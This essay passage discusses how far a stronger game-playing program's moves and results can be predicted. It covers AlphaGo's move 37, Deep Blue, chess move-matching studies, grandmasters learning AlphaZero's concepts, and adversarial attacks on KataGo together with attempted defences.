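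How likely AlphaGo was to play move 37 is a separate question, because its choice also depended on search and on its estimates of who would win. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), Kat Bailey concluded from the published description of the program that it could easily have played something else. If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo again, the new version might never have tried such moves in games against itself, and so might never have learned their value. Even the version that played Lee chose some of the moves in its search at random, so it might not have made the same choice twice. Bailey did not rerun the program to test this, but if the argument is right, even a person with an exact copy of AlphaGo could not have been sure of predicting move 37.

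### How the move looks to a stronger program

KataGo is a free Go program that is much stronger than the AlphaGo that played Lee. In December 2019 the Go website AI Sensei published KataGo's analysis of the game. KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere first and then played the same shoulder hit.

According to KataGo's main developer, a recent KataGo policy network gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search, so it is one of the first moves the program considers. The program's estimate of who is winning hardly changes over move 37 and the two or three moves after it. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about as good. The developer also doubts that finding move 37 depends much on brute calculation, because the move leads to no complicated fight. A player has to judge whether the resulting shapes will be useful 50 or 100 moves later.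 Professionals in 2016 did not have that intuition, but many have since acquired some of it by practising against programs.

Information theorists measure surprise by the probability a forecaster gave to an event before it happened. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is about as surprising as 13 heads in a row from a fair coin, and one with a probability of 25% is as surprising as two heads in a row. Both probabilities are for the same move in the same position, so the amount of surprise depends on the predictor as well as the move, and a better predictor can reduce it to almost nothing.

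The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because AlphaGo's network estimated what a strong human would play, while KataGo's learned from self-play and estimates which move KataGo's own search will prefer. The 25% is therefore not the share of human players who would now choose the shoulder hit. But a commentator with KataGo on a laptop in 2016 would have seen the move among the program's first suggestions, and would probably not have thought that someone had put the stone in the wrong place.

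Hassabis still called the move "decisive" in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. The KataGo analysis is better evidence because it compares the move with the alternatives, and a stone can turn out to be useful even if several other moves would have been just as useful. An's commentary also fits poorly with the claim that move 37 was decisive, because he thought control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame.

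### Lee's move 78

Lee lost the third game as well, which settled the match. In the fourth, on 13 March, AlphaGo led for the first half, and commentators began to think Lee's position was hopeless. On move 78, Lee wedged a stone into the middle of AlphaGo's position. Gu Li, one of China's leading professionals, called it a "divine move" and admitted that he had not foreseen it. Google also put the chance of a human playing this move at 1 in 10,000, and Hassabis told the BBC that AlphaGo had considered it extremely unlikely that Lee would play there.

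AlphaGo replied badly. At move 79 it estimated its chance of winning at 70%. At move 87 the estimate fell sharply, and AlphaGo then made a string of very bad moves. It was programmed to resign when its estimate fell below 20%, and it did so after 180 moves. Google's running commentary, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), attributes Lee's win to a brilliant move followed by a mistake from AlphaGo, and he probably needed both to win.

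A forecast of 70% should be wrong three times in ten, so one loss does not prove that AlphaGo's estimates were badly calibrated. But Go involves no luck, and a sudden collapse eight moves later suggests that AlphaGo had missed something already on the board. David Ormerod, who analysed the games for the website Go Game Guru, suspected that the search was at fault. To save time, the program barely searches lines of play that seem improbable, so it can miss one that matters a great deal. Ormerod was guessing, since nobody had yet analysed what went wrong inside the program. If he was right, AlphaGo was unprepared for move 78 partly because it had estimated that a person was unlikely to play it.

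Vinge's Principle concerns only a weaker predictor facing a stronger player, so move 78 does not contradict it. A stronger player may also fail to foresee a weaker one's moves, particularly if the weaker one is good at something the stronger one does badly. KataGo's developer reports that sharp tactical fights are still the weakest part of modern programs, and that professionals occasionally calculate them better. Researchers have since beaten KataGo by looking for its blind spots.

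The failure also matters for predicting outcomes. In game 2, AlphaGo's estimate was a better guide to the winner than the professionals were. Three days later, the same kind of estimate was wrong at a decisive moment for Lee, and nobody watching it could have known. A program estimates its chance of winning with the same search that chooses its moves, so if the search misses something, both the estimate and the move can be wrong.

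### Telling a deep move from a mistake

By the final game, observers had become wary of calling any move a mistake. AlphaGo won that game, though its 48th move looked like one. Google acknowledged in its summary that it "could have been a creative and effective new move", but Redmond compared it with the mistake in game 4, and Hassabis said that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early on.

Kasparov was clearly winning the first game of his 1997 rematch with Deep Blue when the machine made a rook move that lost at once. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's programmers, told the radio producer Stephanie Foo for *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014) that the machine had been calculating a move that would have prolonged the game, then switched to a different one at the last second. Campbell heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move, but a bug had made Deep Blue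 choose it at random.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who led the machine's design, gives the same explanation in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. The online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* quotes the relevant pages. The same fault, which involved how the program managed its time, had already made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. Hsu's colleague Joe Hoane fixed it the night after the first game, more than a month after it first troubled the team.

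The same discussion shows how easily a fault can be mistaken for depth. Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer who knew as much about chess programs as almost anybody, at first dismissed the story of a random move. According to another participant, he also offered an analysis in which the rook move might have been the best one for a machine that had searched extremely deeply. He could not identify the bug from the move alone, and changed his mind when he saw the quotations from Hsu.

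The rook move is an exception to Campbell's observation that a strong program's strange moves are nearly always good. His team recognised the mistake because they had seen the bug before and could see from the machine's calculations that it had ranked another move higher a moment earlier. Kasparov's team knew only the move and the machine's reputation.

It is much less certain whether the bug helped Deep Blue win the match. In the second game, Kasparov resigned in a position he could have drawn. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov overestimated the machine and assumed it would never allow a draw by mistake. According to his aide, Mig Greengard, Kasparov called this "ridiculous" and said the random move had no effect on him. Greengard agreed that Kasparov lost his composure, but attributed it to the second game itself, when Deep Blue avoided a trap that computers usually fell into and then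 played a very strong move.

The strong move was probably Deep Blue's 37th, by coincidence, when it moved a bishop instead of using its queen to go after a pawn. Kasparov believed any computer would have gone for the pawn. But Hyatt posted the machine's log, which shows that Deep Blue preferred the queen move until its search reached depth 11. At that depth the queen move's score fell from 55 to 32, the bishop move scored 37, and Deep Blue switched. Hyatt's own program, Crafty, made the same switch within about 30 seconds on hardware some 15 years newer. So the two moves that people found mysterious had ordinary explanations, in game 1 a programming fault and in game 2 a few more steps of calculation than Kasparov expected.

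### What a handful of games can show

These matches prove that a program can play a good move that experts think is wrong, but they don't show how often this happens. AlphaGo played 517 moves against Lee, and commentators singled out only a few as astonishing. They also disagreed about which moves were unusual. On the day of the second game, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf listed several in *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (2016), including AlphaGo's 13th and 15th moves, which broke professional habits well before move 37. He thought the shoulder hit made the 15th move work. To work out a move-match rate for AlphaGo, someone would have had to write down a guess before each of the 517 moves, because people mostly remember the moves that surprised them.

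A single game cannot show that a surprising move caused the win. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean-language commentator, blamed Lee Sedol's loss in game 2 on late mistakes, made after Lee had run out of main thinking time. Move 37 might have contributed to those mistakes even if it was no better than the alternatives, because Lee spent at least 12 minutes of his two hours on the reply. To find out, we would have to replay the game with a more ordinary move against Lee as he was that day, which is impossible.

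Match results are better evidence about outcomes if there are enough of them. Before the match, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer expected Lee to win, and Hajin Lee, the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the chances were equal. Google admitted that the result surprised everyone, including Google. Even AlphaGo's 4–1 win is fairly weak evidence that it was the stronger player, because an equally strong player would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time.

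The next results were much more convincing. Around New Year 2017, an improved AlphaGo played 60 fast games online, many against leading professionals, and won them all, according to the game records in *AlphaGo*. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win all 60 less than 5% of the time. By May, when AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, it was reasonable to forecast an AlphaGo win, and it won 3–0. People had learned to predict the results from AlphaGo's record without needing to understand its moves.

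### "Move 37" as a label

"Move 37" has since become shorthand for any AI result that is effective and that no person would have thought of. Many people also use it to mean that systems which learn by trial and error can find things that imitating humans never could. KataGo's developer thinks this exaggerates how special the move was. Top professionals also play moves that strong amateurs would not consider, and the developer thinks move 37 differs from those only in degree.

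Hassabis used the label in 2026 for AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves computer code and that found a new way to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). As with the original, people had not found the method themselves. But anyone can check that a multiplication method gives the right answer, so mathematicians never had to wonder, as Redmond did, whether they were looking at a mistake. Hassabis also concedes that AlphaGo fell short of true invention, which would require a system to create a game as deep as Go.

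The mathematician Kit Yates applied the label to a bigger result in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, a famous statement about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It had passed the official checks by the next day, whereas judging move 37 took years and stronger programs. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis was true, so the surprise was that anyone had proved it. Yates's main point is that AI has overtaken people at one of the hardest things they do, which makes the proof more like AlphaGo's victory in the match than like any one of its moves.

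A closer parallel came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of dots in a pattern can be exactly one unit apart. The model drew on ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, Quanta Magazine reported. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, the mathematician Will Sawin soon used the same approach to find a better pattern. Sawin, Thomas Bloom and their colleagues then used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. The result surprised Bloom, who had already thought about the conjecture quite a bit, and he remarked that people try harder once they know something might be possible. Go players took up AlphaGo's ideas in much the same way, but they had only its moves to study, whereas the mathematicians had a proof.

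## Measurements of how far a stronger player's moves can be predicted

Two groups of researchers have measured move-match rates in chess by having neural networks predict the moves of Stockfish, a program much stronger than any person. They then had each network play the moves it predicted. A player who could predict every move would be as strong as Stockfish, and these experiments show the strength of a player who can predict about half of them.

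### Learning to guess Stockfish's moves

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ChessBench, a public dataset for testing programs that learn chess. It contains about 530 million positions from 10 million games that people played on Lichess. In each position, Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on every legal move and estimated the player's chance of winning after it. The move with the best estimate counted as Stockfish's choice. One copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to do this.

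Each network was trained on one of three prediction targets. Some learned only to predict Stockfish's move, an approach called behavioural cloning. Others learned to estimate the chance of winning from a position, and chose the move that left the opponent with the lowest estimated chance. The rest learned to estimate the chance of winning after a particular move, and chose the move with the highest estimate. None searched further ahead.

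Small networks with 9 million parameters each chose the same move as Stockfish in 56.7% of test positions when trained to predict moves, 58.5% when trained to evaluate positions, and 63.0% when trained to evaluate moves. Chess positions have about 31 legal moves on average, so all three networks did far better than chance.

Ruoss and colleagues then had the three networks play each other. The network that judged moves matched Stockfish about six percentage points more often than the one that named moves, and was 492 Elo points stronger, which gives it an expected score of about 94% against it. The network that judged positions matched Stockfish only 1.8 percentage points more often than the one that named moves, but was 257 Elo points stronger.

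Part of the gap came from the amount of training data, because each position provides only one best move but about 30 moves to evaluate. When all three networks were trained on the same number of examples, the two that estimated winning chances were about equally strong, and the one that predicted the best move was still about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that it was weaker because its training data showed only which move was best. A network that hasn't been trained on how bad the other moves are will probably make worse mistakes when it picks the wrong move.

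The study's largest network had 270 million parameters and was trained on all 10 million games. In a tournament among programs it reached a rating of 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. At those ratings, it would be expected to score about 9% of the points against Stockfish. Match rates were published only for the small networks, so the study doesn't show how often the largest one picks Stockfish's move. The largest network was at least fast enough to be useful for forecasting, since it took 57 milliseconds on average to choose a move and Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds.

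In one of their smaller experiments, they gave Stockfish up to half a second per move instead of a twentieth of a second, and trained a new small network to predict its moves at each time limit. More time should make Stockfish stronger, but the match rate did not fall. It rose from 62.2% to 63.0%, which is too small a change to mean much. The predictor also changed, because each network learned from the moves of the version it was predicting. Even so, the result counts against the idea that extra skill always makes individual moves harder to predict.

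### What a match rate of 49% is worth

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with less data and a new kind of network. The network predicts the next four moves and the positions between them. It starts with a blank sequence and fills it in over 20 rounds. Each time, it erases its least certain predictions and tries them again, so its predictions of later moves can change its prediction of the first. This method, called diffusion, is better known for generating images.

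When Ye and colleagues trained the network to write out only the four moves, it matched Stockfish 15% of the time, compared with 41% when it also wrote out the positions. The table gives some of their results, with the expected score against Stockfish calculated from the ratings.

| Network | Training games | Match rate | Rating | Expected score against Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the move | 10,000 | 22% | 1075 | 0.01% |
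| Names the move | 100,000 | 37% | 1467 | 0.1% |
| Judges each move | 100,000 | 40% | 1521 | 0.1% |
| Diffusion | 10,000 | 41% | 1728 | 0.4% |
| Diffusion | 100,000 | 49% | 1995 | 1.8% |
| Stockfish itself | – | 100% | 2689 | 50% |

The best network chose Stockfish's move 49% of the time and was rated 694 Elo points below Stockfish, so its expected score against Stockfish would be about 2%. The expected scores for the weaker networks are rougher, because the Elo formula is unreliable for players so far apart in rating.

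These figures show Vingean unpredictability in a single experiment. Someone using the best network to predict Stockfish's next move would be right about half the time, but could be confident that Stockfish would take about 98% of the points against that network. With the weakest network in the table, they would be right about the move about one time in five and almost certain of the result.

Across the ten networks that Ye and colleagues tested, a higher match rate nearly always went with a higher rating. The exception was a network that matched Stockfish 29% of the time and was about 100 points weaker than one that matched it 27% of the time. The rating difference per percentage point varied between the two studies. In the diffusion study, a rise in match rate from 22% to 49% came with a gain of 920 points, or about 34 points for each percentage point. In ChessBench, the network that judged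 positions and the one that named moves differed by 143 points for each percentage point.

A match rate can also be used to estimate the chance of writing out Stockfish's side of a game in advance. If a predictor sees the actual position before each guess and has an independent 63% chance of naming each move, its chance of naming 40 moves in a row is 0.63 to the power of 40, or about one in a hundred million. On average, it would miss about 15 of the 40.

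Correct predictions are not really independent, and some positions are much easier to predict than others. If the predictor were certain to get 20 of the 40 moves right and had a 26% chance on each of the rest, its average accuracy would still be 63%, but its chance of predicting all 40 would be about one in 500 billion. Long games with a fairly even mix of easy and hard positions are therefore even harder to predict in full than the simple calculation suggests.

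### Harmless misses and fatal ones

A match rate counts every wrong guess equally, although some are harmless and others lose the game. In many positions the best move is obvious, for example when a player can recapture a piece. In others, several moves are about equally good, so the stronger player's choice between them hardly matters. Only a few positions in a game have a single good move that is also hard to find.

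Suppose a 40-move game contains 25 obvious moves, 12 choices between equally good moves and 3 critical positions. A weak player who finds every obvious move, agrees with Stockfish on 6 of the 12 choices and misses all 3 critical moves matches Stockfish on 77.5% of moves, and probably loses. A strong player who finds every obvious and critical move and agrees with Stockfish on 4 of the 12 choices matches it on 80%.

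In many ChessBench positions, the move labeled best is partly a matter of chance. When Stockfish gave several moves the same value, Ruoss and colleagues picked one arbitrarily. They also gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so a mate in three counted as no better than a mate in five. A network could therefore choose a winning move and still be marked wrong.

A slightly weakened copy of Stockfish often chooses a different move from the original, even though both share the same code and judge positions by the same rules. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020), a study of online chess, compared versions of Stockfish that searched to different depths. The version that looked 15 ply ahead chose the same move as the 11-ply version in 69% of positions and as the 9-ply version in 63%.

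The strongest version of Leela, an open-source program built on the same principles as DeepMind's AlphaZero, agreed with 15-ply Stockfish only 47% of the time, about as often as 5-ply Stockfish did. A low match rate is therefore weak evidence that the predictor is the worse player, because two strong programs with different methods also choose different moves about half the time.

Misses that lose the game are rarer. Ruoss and colleagues had chess masters review their largest network's games, and the masters found that it usually lost to other programs because of a single tactical blunder. In one game it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost a piece to a simple pawn advance. The masters also found that its judgments often matched Stockfish's. In one game it strongly favored a different move and rated its position as better, but its evaluation changed one move later. Further analysis suggested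 that Stockfish had been right.

### How well the ratings forecast results

Ratings predict game results rather than individual moves, and the ChessBench study also shows how easily such predictions can go wrong. The largest network earned a Lichess rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, when it played only people, but 2299 when it played mostly other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People tend to resign in lost positions, whereas programs play on and sometimes escape. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish an occasional blunder that people would miss.

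The network sometimes drew or lost games that it had correctly rated as won, which is particularly relevant to forecasting. In an overwhelming position, many moves had an estimated winning chance close to 100%, and the network had no memory of the plan behind its previous move, so it could drift between plans without winning. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed the assessment.

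They also tested a small network on Fischer random chess, in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. Its rating was 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in this variant, although the rules for moving the pieces are almost the same. If the two ratings are comparable, someone who relied on the ordinary rating would expect an even contest against an opponent rated 2054, but the opponent would take about 95% of the points.

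### Can a stronger player predict a weaker one?

A program's strength alone is little help in predicting weaker players' moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested programs on the moves of Lichess players in nine groups, with ratings from 1100 to 1900, using about 500,000 positions from each group's games. They left out the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

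Stockfish matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time, depending on its search depth and the player's rating. The versions that searched deepest were generally the best at predicting players of almost every level, including weak ones, but even the best versions predicted 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones. Limiting Stockfish's search made it weaker without making its mistakes resemble a weak player's. Leela did somewhat better, matching up to 46% of human moves.

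McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine networks, called Maia, on human games, one for each rating group, with 12 million games each. The networks matched 46% to 52.9% of human moves, and each did best with players close to the level it had learned from. For example, the network trained on 1500-rated players did best at predicting 1700-rated players, matching 52.2% of their moves.

Maia predicts human moves better without search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let it look ahead through a few lines of play, its match rate fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search finds better moves, but a typical amateur does not necessarily play them. Giving the network the previous six moves by each side raised its match rate by about 3 points, perhaps because a person's plan can be partly inferred from their recent moves.

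Good moves were easier to predict than bad ones, and positions with one clearly best move were easier than positions with several good ones. Maia still predicted large mistakes better than Leela did. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to make a serious mistake, defined as a move that cuts the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. It outperformed simpler methods, so some human errors are predictable.

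Maia predicted at most 52.9% of amateurs' moves, while small networks predicted 57% to 63% of Stockfish's. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different positions, and ChessBench kept the openings, which are easier to predict. But it shows that a player can be hard to predict without being strong. Two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position, so no single guess can match both.

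Some of the agreement between programs probably comes from similar designs rather than similar strength. Maia is built like Leela but learned from amateurs. Its network trained on 1900-rated players chose the strongest Leela's move in 63% of positions, slightly more often than the next version of Leela that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared (62%). The same Maia network agreed with 15-ply Stockfish in only 46%. Anyone trying to forecast a particular system would therefore do well to use a predictor of the same kind.

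### Teaching grandmasters to predict AlphaZero

The experiments described so far used programs as predictors. In 2023 a team at DeepMind and Oxford tested whether the best human players could learn to predict the moves of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues published the study first as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and then as a journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

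Schut and colleagues started from the premise that AlphaZero's network encodes chess knowledge that people lack. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already reported that many human chess ideas can be read from the network, even though it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues wanted to find the ideas missing from human play and teach them to people.

They treated an idea, or "concept", as a direction in the network's internal activity. For any position, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse line from the same search. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that gave the preferred line a higher score at every step:

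minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line and the worse line, respectively. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in v, and minimising it makes most of them zero, so that v picks out as little as possible. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. They compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branch off at different points, to reduce the chance of finding a meaningless v.

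The search for concepts covered only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In these positions, a late improvement in AlphaZero's play had changed its choice of move. With a 75-point gap, the stronger version would be expected to score about 61% of the points against the weaker.

The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the rest. They then tested whether patterns of network activity from AlphaZero's games could reproduce a concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original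 candidates.

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and had to find the best move. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's moves and calculated lines for the same puzzles, without naming or explaining the concepts. Finally, the grandmasters tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move, so the score measured how often the grandmasters predicted the move of a stronger program.

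Before the teaching, the four grandmasters, who are among the best players in the world, matched AlphaZero's move in 0 of 12, 4 of 12, 3 of 12 and 6 of 16 positions, or 25% overall. Afterwards, they matched it in 5 of 12, 7 of 12, 5 of 12 and 7 of 15, or 47% overall. Schut and colleagues had chosen the positions for their difficulty, so the grandmasters would surely match AlphaZero's move more often in ordinary games.

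One puzzle shows what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to g5, so that Black would push a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The grandmaster called this "clever". The pawn's new position weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster found none of the four moves for this concept before the teaching and two afterwards.

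The teaching failed for another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space. The grandmaster had found AlphaZero's pawn advance in one of the early puzzles, but in the final test he considered the program's move and rejected it because of a reply that seemed to keep Black's extra material. Schut and colleagues say that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose another, which suggests that they had learned to see its ideas but did not yet trust them.

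The study by Schut and colleagues is too small to give a reliable estimate of how much people can learn. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Given those results and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts would be at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that minimum.

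Apart from chance, the grandmasters may have improved because the new puzzles were easier or because they had learned to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group that saw unrelated lines from AlphaZero, which would have helped to separate learning a concept from learning that the answers were usually surprising. Schut and colleagues think top players are less likely than others to improve just by learning to look for strange moves, because they already look for unusual ideas all the time.

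If the gain was real, the grandmasters also became better at playing those positions, as Vinge's Principle implies. But they narrowed the gap only after seeing the program's choices.

### A chess program that explains its moves

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026), Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen of Princeton tried to build a chess program that could teach. They made QUEEN by joining a version of Leela to a small language model, with extra connections that let the language model use Leela's internal activity as it writes. For each position, QUEEN recommends a move, lists the line of play it predicts will follow and explains the choice in ordinary English.

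QUEEN's language model was first trained to answer factual questions about positions, such as which pieces attack a square. It was then trained on about 8,600 explanations written by a larger language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. QUEEN then improved through seven rounds of practice. In each round it analysed the positions that would follow from three promising moves, and another language model combined the analyses into one explanation of the original position. Stockfish helped to remove explanations whose recommended lines were worse than before, and QUEEN learned from the rest.

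QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of the median grandmaster on Lichess. The larger language models in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 2071 and 2201. Each rating comes from only 32 games, and QUEEN's fell by about 100 points after one of the rounds, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between QUEEN and the larger models is too big for this to matter much.

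To avoid the main fault of match rates, Bhaskar and colleagues counted how often QUEEN's move was not a mistake, which they defined as a move that lowers the expected winning chance by at least 10 percentage points compared with Stockfish's best. In 1,000 positions from human games, 97.1% of its moves were not mistakes. If mistakes are independent, QUEEN would play a 40-move game without one about 31% of the time. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 89%, the chance would be about 1%.

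A forecast that QUEEN's next move will not be a mistake falls between predicting the move and predicting the winner. It doesn't identify the move, but if correct, it limits how much harm the move can do. For safety, that may be more useful than a high match rate. In chess, however, people can make this forecast only because Stockfish can judge the moves, and many tasks have no judge stronger than the system being judged.

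QUEEN's explanations could also, in principle, help people predict its moves. Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN simply copied Leela's choice and added a reason, using 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. QUEEN chose the same move as Leela in 46.2% of them. That is good evidence that it was not just copying, but it does not show that the reasons it gives are the ones behind its choice, since a program could choose a move some other way and write the reasons afterwards.

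The line of play in each explanation forecasts QUEEN's own later moves, and it is often wrong. QUEEN's first move was sound in 97.1% of the positions from human games, but the whole line was free of mistakes in only 66.6%. So in about 30% of positions, the first move was sound but a later move by one side or the other was a mistake. A reader who relied on the line would then probably expect the wrong move, because QUEEN will probably play something better when the game reaches its own mistake, and a good opponent will avoid theirs.

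QUEEN's written explanations have a similar weakness. Bhaskar and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to grade them from 1 to 5, and they scored 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for using chess ideas correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own explanations 3.61 for correct use of chess ideas. It may have graded itself too generously, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN invents patterns that are not on the board and that its training can pass such errors from one round to the next. A reader could therefore follow a fluent explanation and still form the wrong expectation of what QUEEN will do next.

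Playing strength, sound lines and another model's grades do not show whether an explanation makes QUEEN more predictable. Researchers could test this by adapting the grandmaster study. They could show one group of players QUEEN's moves with its explanations and another group the moves alone, then ask both to predict QUEEN's moves in new positions.

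## Experiments in which the expected success failed or brought unwanted effects

A strong system that people rely on to succeed may fail, or it may succeed but cause harm along the way.

In 2022, it seemed very safe to predict that KataGo would win a game of Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo was about as strong as a top-100 European player even without search, and much stronger than the best humans when it followed 4,096 lines of play before each move. They nevertheless trained a program that beat KataGo nearly every time.

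### How a weak program beat KataGo

Like KataGo, the attacking program, or adversary, combined a neural network with search. KataGo trains by playing against itself, so its search can treat the opponent as a copy of itself. The adversary instead trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The researchers let it submit any position to that network but gave it no access to the network's internal workings. They trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

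The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game early, at a point where the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against ending games too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played against the repaired program.

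They repeated the training against the repaired program, and the second adversary exploited a real gap in KataGo's judgement. In one class of positions, KataGo badly misjudges whether a large group of its own stones is safe. The adversary steers the game into such a position and captures the group. It won all 1,000 games when the original KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo followed 4,096 lines per move. More search helped KataGo, but even with ten million lines per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

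The adversary is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it. This is a problem for Elo ratings, which give each player a single number and so imply that someone who beats a champion should also beat a beginner. The adversary's rating should be about 620 points above KataGo's based on their games against each other, but far below it based on the adversary's games against amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, then learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Playing online without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically any human or machine.

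In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate failed in a similar way after Lee Sedol's move 78, but that was a single game.

Vinge's Principle only rules out predicting all of a stronger player's moves, so these results don't contradict it. The adversary did not need accurate predictions. Its search assumed that KataGo would choose each move without searching, although KataGo did search. A slower version that simulated KataGo's full search did no better when KataGo searched up to 128 lines per move. Pelrine had no copy of KataGo to consult and needed to know only one kind of mistake it makes.

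The other half of Vingean unpredictability, the confidence that the stronger side will win, fails here. Suppose KataGo beats ordinary opponents 99.9% of the time, and one opponent in 20 uses the attack. Searching 4,096 lines per move, KataGo would win about 95% of its games. A prediction that KataGo would win would be right for 19 of the 20 opponents and badly wrong for the one using the attack. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but its record could not have revealed the weakness because, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it before.

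### Why practice did not remove the weakness

A program that plays millions of games against itself can still miss its own blind spots, because it encounters only the positions that its own style of play leads to. A commenter in *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, reported that KataGo's training run was changed to start a few tenths of a percent of its practice games from positions of the dangerous kind, and that within two months its judgement of many such positions had changed dramatically. The commenter inferred that these positions had previously been much rarer than that in training, too rare for the network to learn a general method for judging them.

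Self-play can also teach a program to rate a lost position as good. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested this kind of training on two games small enough for a computer to work out perfect play. It counted positions in which the player to move should have lost but won the practice game because the opponent, which is the same program, missed the winning reply. Training then treats the win as evidence that the position was good, and both sides can keep making the same mistake. Results from two small games cannot show how much this matters in Go, but they show that a program can play better than any person and still be far from perfect.

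### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the old adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo followed only 32 lines per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 lines per move, using a slight variation of the attack.

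Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence and tried two more. In the first, they repeated a training cycle for nine rounds. Each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its practice games, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. The new program reached about the level of top human players when it searched deeply, and it won two of three games against professionals.

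Each defended program faced an adversary trained specifically against it:

| Program under attack | Lines searched per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practised on the weak positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
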